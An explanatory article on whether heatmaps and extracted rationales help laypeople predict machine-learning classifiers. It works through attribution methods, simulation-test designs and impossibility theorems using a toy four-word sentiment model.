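# Do heatmaps and extracted rationales help laypeople predict what a model will do?

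## What heatmaps and extracted rationales show

Heatmaps and extracted rationales explain a single output of a machine-learning model by marking the parts of the input that mattered most to it, such as pixels in a photograph, words in a review or columns in a table. By 2013 researchers were drawing heatmaps for neural networks that classify photographs, and the idea soon spread to text and tabular data. Developers use these explanations to look for faults in their models. The evidence is mixed on whether they also help people with no training in machine learning predict what a model will do on other inputs.

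Most of the models in this literature are classifiers. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. This label is the model's output, and it depends on a number called the score. In the simplest case, the model computes one score and outputs "positive" if it is above zero and "negative" if it is below. With more classes, the model computes a score for each and outputs the class with the highest score.

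A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define it as a list (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of the part xᵢ to the prediction relative to a baseline, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. A heatmap, or saliency map, is a feature attribution drawn as colour over the image or text.

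### A model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a sentiment model has weights for only four words. It adds up the weights of the ones it finds in a review, and its cut-off is zero. Here is the sum for the review "Great cast, funny script, slow ending".

| Word | Weight in the model | Times in the review | Contribution | Highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | +2.0 | 1 | +2.0 | strong green |
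| funny | +1.5 | 1 | +1.5 | lighter green |
| slow | −1.0 | 1 | −1.0 | pale red |
| dull | −2.5 | 0 | 0 | none |

The score is 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 2.5, so the output is "positive". The usual formula for converting scores to probabilities gives about 92%. The contributions are the feature attribution, and the review with its three coloured words is the heatmap.

Heatmaps and extracted rationales have no standard colour scheme. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) uses green for evidence that supports a model's diagnosis of flu ("sneeze" and "headache") and red for evidence against it ("no fatigue"). In a single figure of *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), red marks the evidence for a class in some maps and blue marks it in others.

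The heatmap also leaves out the largest weight in the model. "Dull" does not occur in this review, so it gets no colour.

### How the methods get their scores

A deep network has no such list of weights. The effect of one pixel or word on the score depends on the others, so some procedure has to assign the contributions, and procedures differ in how they define a contribution.

The oldest common method uses gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model like the one above and approximate the network by a linear function near the given image. For each pixel they compute the gradient, which is how fast the class score changes as the pixel changes, and plot its absolute value. For the review model, this gives the absolute values of the weights, so "dull" ranks highest at 2.5. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is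 relevant in a text document?*, use a photograph of a car to explain that gradients show what would make it more or less a car, but not what makes it a car in the first place.

Gradients can also miss a feature that plainly matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although the output would have been 0 without it. Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance:

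aᵢ = (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × (average gradient for xᵢ along the path)

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is their product, 1, which is exactly the change in output. In general, the method's attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that completeness still holds when another path replaces the straight one.

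Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions*, passes a model's score back through the network one layer at a time. At each step, the method splits a unit's share of the score among the units that feed it, in proportion to how much each fed in, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. The values that reach the pixels form the heatmap, with positive values for the class and negative values against it. On the review model, this method and integrated gradients (with an empty review as the baseline) both reproduce the contributions in the table.

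Occlusion is the easiest heatmap method to understand. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the classifier's output at each position. In a photograph of a dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" drops sharply when the square covers the dog's face, and the most probable label becomes "tennis ball" if the ball is still visible.

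Occlusion requires running the model again for every position of the square. Selvaraju and colleagues get very similar pictures with far less computation using Grad-CAM, which works on the last convolutional layer of an image network. That layer consists of coarse grids, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, and each grid responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative values to zero. The method then stretches the result over the photograph as a blurry patch that shows only evidence for the class.

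LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, does not require access to the inside of the model. It deletes words at random from the input (or greys out patches of an image), collects the model's outputs on the altered copies, and fits a small linear model to them, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The small model's weights are the explanation, and a cap on the number of words keeps it readable. LIME cannot explain some kinds of behaviour. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no particular patch is responsible, so greying out patches will not reveal the rule.

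SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), is based on game theory. It starts from a base value, the model's average output when none of the features is known, then reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. Because the order can matter, it averages these changes over all orders. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's score is weight × (value − average value). Suppose each of the four words appears in one review in ten. The base value is then 0, "great" gets +1.8, "funny" +1.35 and "slow" −0.9. "Dull" gets +0.25 because its absence raises the expected output. The sum is again 2.5.

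For one missing word in a model with four known weights, gradients give 2.5, integrated gradients give 0 and SHAP gives +0.25. All three values are correct, but they measure different quantities. The methods can also disagree about features that are present. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first input, while averaging over the orders in which the inputs are added splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". A person looking at a heatmap cannot tell from its colours which quantity it shows.

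### Extractive rationales

An extractive rationale is a subset of the input's words or sentences, offered as the reason for the output. Each word is either included or left out, without a score or sign. For the review above, "great" and "funny" would be enough, because on their own they score 3.5 and the output is still "positive".

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a model that produces such rationales as part of making a prediction. One network, the generator, selects pieces of the text, and a second, the encoder, makes the prediction from those pieces alone. The two train together without human-marked rationales, under penalties that favour short and coherent selections. The design is attractive because the encoder never receives the discarded words, although the generator does, since it selects from the whole text. *Interpretable Neural Predictions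 with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) explains that a rationale is usually required to be short, so that it is clear what matters most, and sufficient, so that a correct prediction can follow from it alone. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) presents a way to extract rationales after the fact that also aims to match the words humans would pick.

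*Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, defines a free-text explanation, by contrast, as a textual justification that is not tied to the words of the input. An example is "The reviewer liked the jokes more than they minded the pacing", since neither "jokes" nor "pacing" occurs in the review. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a shift in research towards free text and step-by-step reasoning, but researchers have also adapted attribution methods to language models that write long answers. Some newer variants score pairs of words or phrases. In Sun's fact-checking example, ordinary highlighting can mark "USA" and "California" but cannot show that the model connected them.

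### Local and global, faithful and plausible

Heatmaps and rationales are usually local explanations, meaning that each explains one output. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across many inputs. For the toy model, the list of four weights is global and the coloured review is local, which is why "dull" appears in the list but not in the review. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter a great deal globally and not at all in a given case, or the other way round. They suggest showing people several explained examples, chosen to cover as many of the important words as possible with little repetition. People still have to infer the model's general behaviour from those examples.

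An explanation can also be wrong about the model. Faithfulness, or correctness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the output, while plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate the two. An example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows how much they can differ. A classifier distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and LIME marked "Posting", "Host" and "Re" as its reasons. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The heatmap looked implausible because the model had learned to rely on words that have nothing to do with either topic.

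Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about explanations that are convincing but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with such an explanation and takes it for the model's actual reasoning. They also construct a heatmap that marks random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this heatmap because the nicer-looking highlights would steer them towards the correct outputs, but it would misstate the reasons for every output. Better decisions therefore don't prove that a heatmap is faithful. Asking people whether it looks faithful doesn't help either, because anyone able to judge that would already understand the model.

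Researchers test faithfulness by changing the input. An explanation does well on comprehensiveness if removing the marked words lowers the model's confidence in its output, and on sufficiency if the marked words alone preserve the output. In the toy model, "great" and "funny" pass both tests, and removing them lowers the score to −1.0 and flips the label. With real models, explanations pass to varying degrees, and the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. Sun compared several kinds of highlighting and found a tension between faithfulness and agreement with human annotators, most clearly when the highlights were pairs of phrases. Choosing the explanation that looks most like a human's can therefore give a somewhat less accurate picture of the model.

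### The promise under test

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the "implicit promise" of heatmaps, that people who see what the model attends to will understand how it decides. The promise holds only if the explanation is accurate about the model and that accuracy helps people understand it. Researchers often test this understanding by asking people to predict the model's outputs, and they call a model simulatable to the extent that people can do so.

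Someone who has seen the toy model's contributions for the first review can work out that "Funny but slow" scores +0.5 and comes out positive, but can't tell how the word "dull" would affect a review's score. Real heatmaps often show less, because they mark where the evidence is but not what about it counted. In Baer and colleagues' task, a perfectly accurate heatmap marked the part of a curve that decided the class, but participants still had to discover for themselves that a peak there meant one class and a valley meant the other.

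A layperson here is someone without training in machine learning, so a doctor reading the flu prediction is a layperson. Only some of the participants in published experiments fit that definition. Ribeiro and colleagues hired crowdworkers with basic knowledge of religion for the newsgroup task, but used graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course for another task that required understanding spurious correlations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates with at least one course in computer science or statistics, because the explanations involved conditional probabilities. Their LIME explanations listed five features with estimated weights, an intercept, the sum of the weights and the predicted output, so reading them took more arithmetic than reading a coloured sentence. Baer and colleagues recruited 200 people online, all with at least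 a bachelor's degree, and 66 of them reported a technical background.

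## How researchers measure whether people can predict a model

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. The four-word review model meets this standard. A linear model with 50,000 word weights is harder to classify, because nobody could hold it in mind, yet scoring a ten-word review takes only ten look-ups and a sum. Lipton notes that decision trees can likewise grow very large while each input still follows one short path. Simulatability may therefore come in two kinds, one that depends on the model's size and one that depends on the work needed to compute a single output. Lipton also argues that linear models and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since a big enough one can be less transparent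 than a compact neural network.

A heatmap can't make a deep network simulatable in this sense, because the person would still have to do millions of multiplications. Lipton puts saliency maps in a separate category, post-hoc explanations, which may be useful without showing how the model works.

Most experiments on heatmaps use a looser definition of simulatability. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed giving people an explanation and asking them only to predict the model's output, however they arrive at it. They recommended such simplified tasks for lay participants, who are cheaper and easier to find than doctors or lawyers. People had already been asked to predict outputs in earlier experiments. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, cite studies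 from 2011 and 2014 that used decision trees and other classifiers. But letting people work from an explanation instead of the model's parameters meant that a deep network could count as simulatable too. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, adopted a definition of this kind in 2019: a user's ability to predict a model's behaviour from its explanation.

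### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, a person sees an input x and has to predict the model's output, f(x). An answer is correct if it matches f(x), even when the model is wrong. If the model labels a glowing review "negative", the correct answer is "negative".

Counterfactual simulation has had two meanings. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who ran no experiment, suggested showing people an input, its output and an explanation, and asking what would have to change for the model to give some other output. Hase and Bansal instead showed participants the input, the output, the explanation and an edited input x′, and asked them to predict f(x′). Hase and Bansal preferred this version because it is easier to run at scale than a task in which people invent their own edits. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the term as Hase and Bansal do, while *Rules or Weights?*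 (2026) keeps the older task. Here, "counterfactual simulation" means predicting the output for an edited input, and "editing task" refers to the older version.

| Task | What the person gets | What the person gives | Example from the review model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | a new input | its output | "Funny but slow": positive (+0.5) |
| Counterfactual simulation | an input, its output and an edited version | the output for the edited version | the first review without "great": still positive (+0.5) |
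| Editing task | an input, its output and a different target output | an edit that produces the target | delete "great" and "funny": negative (−1.0) |

Speith and colleagues distinguish predicting what will follow from given conditions from intervening, which means working out what to change to get a chosen result. They think intervening usually takes more knowledge, because the person has to know which variables to change. By their distinction, Hase and Bansal's switch replaced an intervention test with a second kind of prediction test.

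### What happens in a test

A typical test has a learning phase, in which people see inputs with the model's outputs, and a test phase, in which they see new inputs and predict the model's outputs. *ConSim* (2025) adds an initial phase that describes the task and shows any global explanation. Heatmaps and rationales appear in the learning phase, beside the examples they explain.

Hase and Bansal ran their forward test on neural networks that classified film reviews by sentiment and personal records by income. It had four steps:

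1. Participants studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the inputs from step 2 again.

The change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4 is the estimated effect of the explanations. The counterfactual test had no separate learning phase. In both rounds, participants saw the original input, its true label, the model's output and an edited version of that input. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of the original output.

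Participants had to answer every question. If they could have skipped some, someone who answered only the 10 easiest of 40 questions and got 9 right would have scored 90%, which would make explanations that apply to few cases look more helpful than they are.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) assigned each participant to only one condition. The 1,150 participants, recruited through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, learned to predict image classifiers' outputs over three rounds, each with 5 training images and then 7 test images. During training, some saw heatmaps from one of six methods, and the comparison group saw the same kind of images and outputs without heatmaps. Hase and Bansal's participants had found it hard to remember what they had learned, so Colin and colleagues let people consult the training examples during the test but did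 not show them heatmaps for the test images.

Baer and colleagues instead showed participants a heatmap with every curve. Participants predicted the class of 20 curves with feedback after each, then of 20 more without feedback. Whether this is a valid test depends on how much a heatmap reveals about the model's prediction.

### How a test can mislead

Suppose a program tints a whole review green when the model's output is positive and red when it is negative. In a test with 20 tinted reviews, anyone who spots the pattern can predict all 20 outputs correctly. On the next 20, without the tint, the same people might get only 12 right, because they have learned nothing about which words affect the output. This problem, in which the explanation gives away the model's output, is called leakage. Colin and colleagues use a similar imaginary heatmap to argue for hiding explanations during the test.

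A heatmap can reveal the model's prediction. If the heatmap for the review "Great cast, funny script, slow ending" has two green words and one pale red one, a person could guess "positive" from the colours alone. A rationale consisting of "great" and "funny" would have much the same effect. Hase and Bansal point out that a LIME explanation displays the predicted probability, and they list three earlier studies in which people had to predict the outputs for the same inputs that were being explained.

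Counterfactual simulation reduces the problem of heatmaps revealing the model's output, because participants already know the output for the original input. Baer and colleagues could leave their heatmaps visible because the highlighting marked the decisive stretch of the curve, whose location was chosen independently of the class. Hiding the explanations works for any method, but the test then measures what people have learned from earlier heatmaps. Someone who reads heatmaps well but learns slowly will do badly.

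Another difficulty is that when a model is accurate, someone who has learned something about it can score lower than someone who ignores it. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 reviews correctly. Ann ignores the model, reports what each reviewer plainly meant and scores 90%. Ben has noticed that the model misclassifies sarcastic reviews. He foresees 8 of its 10 errors, but also expects errors on 10 of the reviews that it gets right, so he scores 80 + 8 = 88%.

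Ann and Ben's ranking reverses on a balanced test set, where the model is right on half of the items and wrong on the other half. Ann drops to 50%, while Ben, with the same hit rates as before, scores about 84%. Hase and Bansal balanced their forward test by including equal numbers of correct positives, false positives, correct negatives and false negatives, so answering "positive" every time would also score 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the output. Researchers can also stop people from naming the true label by choosing inputs whose label they don't know. Colin and colleagues balanced their photographs of huskies and wolves, but saw no need to do so for leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart. They also left the true labels out of the training phase, whereas Hase and Bansal had included them.

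Balancing the test makes model errors far more common than in ordinary use, so a person's score is a poor estimate of how often they would predict the model correctly day to day.

A good score also means little without a no-explanation baseline. Suppose people who trained with heatmaps reach 75% on a balanced two-class test, where guessing would get about 50%. If another group saw the same examples and outputs without heatmaps and reached 74%, nearly all of the learning came from seeing the model's outputs, and the heatmaps added one point.

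In *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied how well people could predict a model that detects vehicles in driving scenes. They tested 68 people aged 18 to 30, recruited from a local university, before and after training. Everyone saw training images marked with the model's hits, misses and false alarms, and one group could also switch to heatmaps. After training, participants were better at predicting false alarms and at judging whether covering part of a vehicle would change the output, but the group with heatmaps improved no more than the group without. If Qi and colleagues had tested only the heatmap group, they could easily have credited the heatmaps with the whole gain.

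People with heatmaps might predict the model better than people without them simply because they have more to look at and pay closer attention. To test this, Colin and colleagues gave another group maps of the visually striking parts of each image, computed without the model. If these maps had helped as much as real heatmaps, closer attention would have been the likelier explanation. Baer and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, so their experiment can compare more and less accurate heatmaps but can't show whether either kind is better than none.

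Testing the same people twice introduces practice effects. Suppose a group scores 60% before seeing explanations and 70% afterwards. If a second group takes the test twice without seeing explanations and improves from 60% to 68%, practice accounts for 8 of the 10 points. Fatigue could instead lower the second score and hide a real benefit.

Hase and Bansal argue that any improvement in their second round must come from the explanations, since nothing else changed. Colin and colleagues object that everyone went through the conditions in the same order. This objection is fair, because participants in the forward test studied the 16 examples twice and answered the same questions twice. Hase and Bansal did check for regression to the mean, the tendency of a group that starts unusually low by bad luck to rise on a second attempt. Their largest gains came from groups that had started above average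 or within 1.15 points of it, so regression to the mean is an unlikely cause. This check can't rule out practice, but some of their methods produced no gain, which suggests that practice didn't help much.

Using separate groups removes the problem but takes more participants, because people differ in ability and no one serves as their own comparison. Qi and colleagues combined the two designs by testing both groups before and after training. The two tests used different sets of images, and the order of the sets varied between participants. Newer work on explanations that language models write about themselves, including *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), still uses the before-and-after design.

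### Percentage points and ratios

Once there are two accuracies to compare, researchers can subtract or divide. Hase and Bansal subtract and report percentage points. Colin and colleagues divide:

Utility-K = (accuracy after K training examples with explanations) ÷ (accuracy after K training examples without explanations)

If people predict the model with 60% accuracy without heatmaps and 72% with them, the gain is 12 percentage points and Utility-K is 1.2. A value of 1 means the explanations made no difference, and a value below 1 means they made people's predictions less accurate.

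The two measures can rank results differently. The last column of the table below is based on the assumption that people on a two-class test either know the answer or guess at random. If they know a share k of the answers, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1.

| Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain in points | Utility-K | Share of answers known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 12 | 1.20 | 20% → 44% |
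| 80% | 92% | 12 | 1.15 | 60% → 84% |
| 80% | 96% | 16 | 1.20 | 60% → 92% |

In the first row, people know more than twice as many answers as before, yet the ratio is only 1.2. The maximum possible ratio also depends on the baseline. A group that starts at 50% accuracy can reach 2, while one that starts at 90% can't exceed 1.11, however good the heatmaps are. Comparing Utility-K across tasks of different difficulty is therefore risky, and readers need both accuracies in the ratio to interpret it.

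Colin and colleagues also combine the Utility-K values for different amounts of training into one overall Utility score, the area under the curve of Utility-K against K. If Utility-K is 1.0 after 5 examples and 1.2 after both 10 and 15, the area under that line, divided by its width, is 1.15. The score is higher when explanations help early, but it doesn't show that these explanations did not help after 5 examples.

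Neither the gain nor the ratio shows how uncertain a result is. With 30 people in each group answering 7 questions each, there are 210 answers per group. If the groups' accuracies are 60% and 72%, the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 21 points for the gain and from about 1.04 to 1.38 for the ratio. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat each person's seven answers as unrelated. Hase and Bansal's estimates have margins of roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so their tests could easily miss a modest benefit.

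### Does predicting a model mean understanding it?

Colin and colleagues broadly treat the ability to predict a model's outputs as a test of whether someone understands it. They argue that people call a linear classifier interpretable because they can form a mental picture of it and use that to anticipate its outputs. Someone who has worked out the rules from past cases should be able to apply them to new ones. A prediction test also guards against wishful thinking, because liking an explanation does not make anyone better at predicting. Self-assessment is a weak substitute. Participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment gave five ratings, including how well they felt they understood the AI, and none had a correlation above 0.24 with their accuracy when averaged over the conditions.

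Some philosophers also tie understanding to what a person can do. Speith and colleagues favour this approach because researchers can observe abilities but not mental representations. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) proposes that a person understands an explanation to the extent that they can answer, without relying on luck, questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Counterfactual simulation comes closer to testing this than forward simulation does, though a person who guesses can still expect to score 50% on a balanced test with two possible answers.

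But predicting is only one of the six groups of abilities that Speith and colleagues list. The others are recognising what an output means, assessing whether it is adequate, intervening, explaining and designing. They note that a person can learn to predict from inputs and outputs alone, without knowing what happens in between. Someone who believes that the review model simply counts compliments would predict most of its outputs correctly but be wrong about how it works.

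Baer and colleagues had built the peak-or-valley rule themselves, so they could check whether people who predicted the model well could also describe its rule. After the test, they asked participants to describe the pattern. Of the 51 people who had fully accurate heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly. Of those 23, 12 named the rule, 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Lucky guessing can't explain the 11 who didn't name the rule, because a person tossing a coin would get 16 or more right only about six times in a thousand. Baer and colleagues suggest that some had learned to use the heatmap without grasping the rule, and that others struggled to put an abstract shape into words.

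Stating the rule correctly was the better sign that someone could predict the model. Of the 14 people who did so, 12 scored 80% or more. The link was weaker in the group whose heatmaps overlapped the decisive stretch by only 85%, where 9 of the 17 people who stated the rule scored below 80%. People who know to look for a peak or valley may still make mistakes when the highlighting is slightly off.

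*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) raises an older objection, which also applies to Lipton's strict standard, that copying a process does not imply understanding it. The paper refers to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without knowing the language. Similarly, someone who spoke no English could add up the four weights in the review model and get every output right without being able to say that the model was judging films. Whether that person understands the model depends on what one wants from understanding.

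A prediction test may not show whether an explanation helps people make decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of explanation for a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given percentage. One kind showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. In the prediction test, 183 crowdworkers correctly predicted the AI's answers 64% of the time with either kind. But the two kinds differed in a separate experiment, in which 65 people made their own judgements with the AI's advice and explanations. When the advice was wrong, people still answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar meals but only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists.

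Neither explanation was a heatmap, and the prediction test had weaknesses. It had no group without explanations. Participants also saw the true fat content of each meal, and the AI was right 75% of the time, so they could have scored 75% by always predicting that it would be right. They averaged 64%. A better test might have found a difference. Buçinca and colleagues instead attribute the results to attention. People who have to predict an AI must study its explanations, they argue, while people making a decision can ignore them. Their smaller follow-up fits that account. In it, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and most preferred the similar meals, as participants in the prediction test had. Those who had decided in silence preferred the ingredient lists.

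Baer and colleagues accept that being able to predict a model may not lead to better decisions, but they still regard it as a minimum requirement. They argue that if a heatmap can't help people predict a simple model in a controlled test, it is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice.

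## What feature attributions can reveal in principle

A heatmap can meet its own definition and still leave people unable to predict the model. Integrated gradients and SHAP take the difference between a model's score on the input and its score on a baseline, and divide it among the input's features. Models that behave very differently near the input can have the same score difference. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that methods with two properties, completeness and linearity, have this weakness.

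### Completeness and linearity

The attributions from a complete method, such as integrated gradients, always have this sum:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(baseline)

For SHAP, the average score over a collection of inputs takes the place of f(baseline).

An attribution method is linear if adding models' scores together also adds their attributions. If a linear method gives "great" an attribution of +1 in each of two models that score reviews, it must give "great" +2 in a third model whose score is the sum of theirs. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both linear, and both give zero to any feature that a model doesn't use. So when a model's score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

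SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, as Bilodeau and colleagues show, while LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) do not. The exact Shapley values behind SHAP are too slow to compute for most models. KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate them, has the two properties only in the limit, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Plain gradients are linear but incomplete. In the four-word review model, they sum to 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 − 2.5 = 0, but the example review scores 2.5 more than an empty one.

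### Two models with the same attribution

For example, two models might each compute a score from a single number x. The baseline is 0 and the input to explain is 1.

| | f(x) = x | g(x) = 3x − 2x² |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the baseline, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score at the input, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution from any complete method | 1 | 1 |
| Score at 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.72 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the whole change in score, which is 1 for both models. A person who took this attribution to mean that a larger x gives a larger score would be right about f and wrong about g. As x goes from 1 to 1.2, f rises by 0.2 and g falls by 0.28. If the cut-off for a positive label is 0.9, both models label x = 1 positive, but only f labels x = 1.2 positive.

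The attribution correctly gives the effect of resetting x to 0, which lowers either score by 1. This can be useful in a counterfactual test that deletes words, because in a model that adds up the contributions of its words, deleting a word returns it to the baseline. It doesn't help when the edit slightly increases a feature.

### The theorem and why it holds

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader of a heatmap as someone choosing between two hypotheses, for instance that the model's score rises or that it falls as a feature increases near the input. The reader may use any rule for turning attributions into answers. If the attribution method is complete and linear, the rule's lowest accuracy among models whose score rises and its lowest among models whose score falls add up to at most 100%. Ignoring the heatmap and tossing a coin also reaches 100%, because the coin is right 50% of the time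 in both cases.

The theorem assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions made of several straight pieces. Neural networks easily meet this second condition.

The proof builds pairs of different models that get the same heatmap. Suppose the baseline is x = 0, the input is x = 1, and the question is how the model behaves between x = 0.8 and x = 1.2. One model is the straight line f(x) = x, which rises throughout. The other climbs from 0 at the baseline to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls at the same rate as f rises, passing through 1 at x = 1 and reaching 0.8 at x = 1.2. Both models go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so both get an attribution of 1. Starting the second model at 6 instead of 0 would change its attribution to −5 without altering anything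 between 0.8 and 1.2. The attribution can therefore vary independently of the model's behaviour in that range.

The same construction works with several features, because the model can be a sum of separate functions, one per feature, and each feature's attribution then depends only on its own function. For SHAP, the score to adjust is the average over the baseline collection, and changing the function outside the neighbourhood shifts that average as required.

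Suppose a reader who sees an attribution of 1 answers "rising" 70% of the time. That reader will be right 70% of the time about the first model and 30% of the time about the second. The two rates add up to 100% whatever rule the reader uses, because the attribution is the same for both models.

This is a worst-case result. It shows that misleading models exist in the class, but not how often training on real data produces them. If most real models behaved like f, a reader who took positive attributions to mean "rising" would usually be right, and an experiment with people could find a benefit without contradicting the theorem.

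Even simple functions can produce these failures. For example, with a baseline of 0, the function x² − x has an attribution of about −0.19 at x = 0.75, although the score has been rising since x = 0.5. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for polynomials of the form axⁿ − x, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

### Ways around the theorem

Methods that lack one of the two properties can answer some questions that SHAP and integrated gradients can't. The plain gradient at x = 1 is +1 for f and −1 for g, so it distinguishes the two models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients succeed when the question is local enough. How local it must be depends on the model. At x = 0.7 the gradient of g is +0.2, but the score peaks at 0.75, and by 0.9 it is lower than at 0.7. A person who sees only the gradient can't tell that the peak is so close.

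Another reply is that the proof assumes a rich class of models. If people already knew that a model was simple, they could rule out the proof's partner models and learn more from an attribution. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) work out how simple the model must be. They start with all the models a person considers possible, keep those that match the observed output, and then keep only those that also match the explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step rules out some pattern of outputs on a finite set of other inputs.

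Gradients are informative about straight-line functions because the output and gradient at one point determine the whole function. But if the line may have tiny wiggles, the gradient at a point becomes uninformative, since it may reflect only a wiggle. Limiting how steep the function can be isn't enough to prevent this, so there must also be a limit on how fast its slope can change.

Decision trees reach an output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. Similarly, SHAP is informative about them only if the person knows a limit on the number of questions in a row. SHAP's scores for one loan applicant depend on the model's average score and on its scores for inputs that match the applicant exactly in at least one feature. If all the features are continuous, like income measured to any number of decimals, other applicants will almost never match exactly. A deep enough tree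 can then give those other applicants any scores while the SHAP values stay the same. This part of the argument is less of a concern for tables with columns such as marital status, where exact matches are common.

Günther and colleagues also prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of gradient or SHAP explanations. The proof is about what a person can rule out with certainty, so it leaves open whether people in experiments can learn from a dozen or so heatmaps to predict outputs correctly more often than before. They leave reasoning from probabilities to future work. They accept that explanations can be useful rules of thumb for exploring data or debugging code, and object mainly to relying on them where mistakes have serious consequences. Their results cover tabular data, and they have not extended them to text or language models.

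*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions can fail even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. To see how features that work together can cause difficulty, suppose a model scores 1 if a review contains both "not" and "bad", and 0 otherwise. Integrated gradients and SHAP, with an empty review as the baseline, give each word ½. Someone reading those numbers would expect a score of ½ after deleting "bad", but it drops to 0. Giving the pair a single score of 1 avoids the mistake, and *Sum-of-Parts* argues for attributions to groups of features on similar grounds.

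Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model. To find out whether g rises between 1 and 1.2, one can run it at 1.2. They derive how many queries are enough for a reliable answer, which in one of their examples is 20,000. A computer could practically run that many and show a person the result. But someone has to think of each question first, whereas the hope is that a heatmap will help people with inputs they have not yet seen.

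### How far a local explanation holds

In the four-word review model, "great" has the same weight in every review, so what a person learns about it from one heatmap applies to all of them. In a deep network, a word's effect can change with the words around it. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) call the range of inputs over which a local explanation holds its "coverage". They paired coverage with precision, how often people are right when they think they can predict the model, and with the effort that predicting takes.

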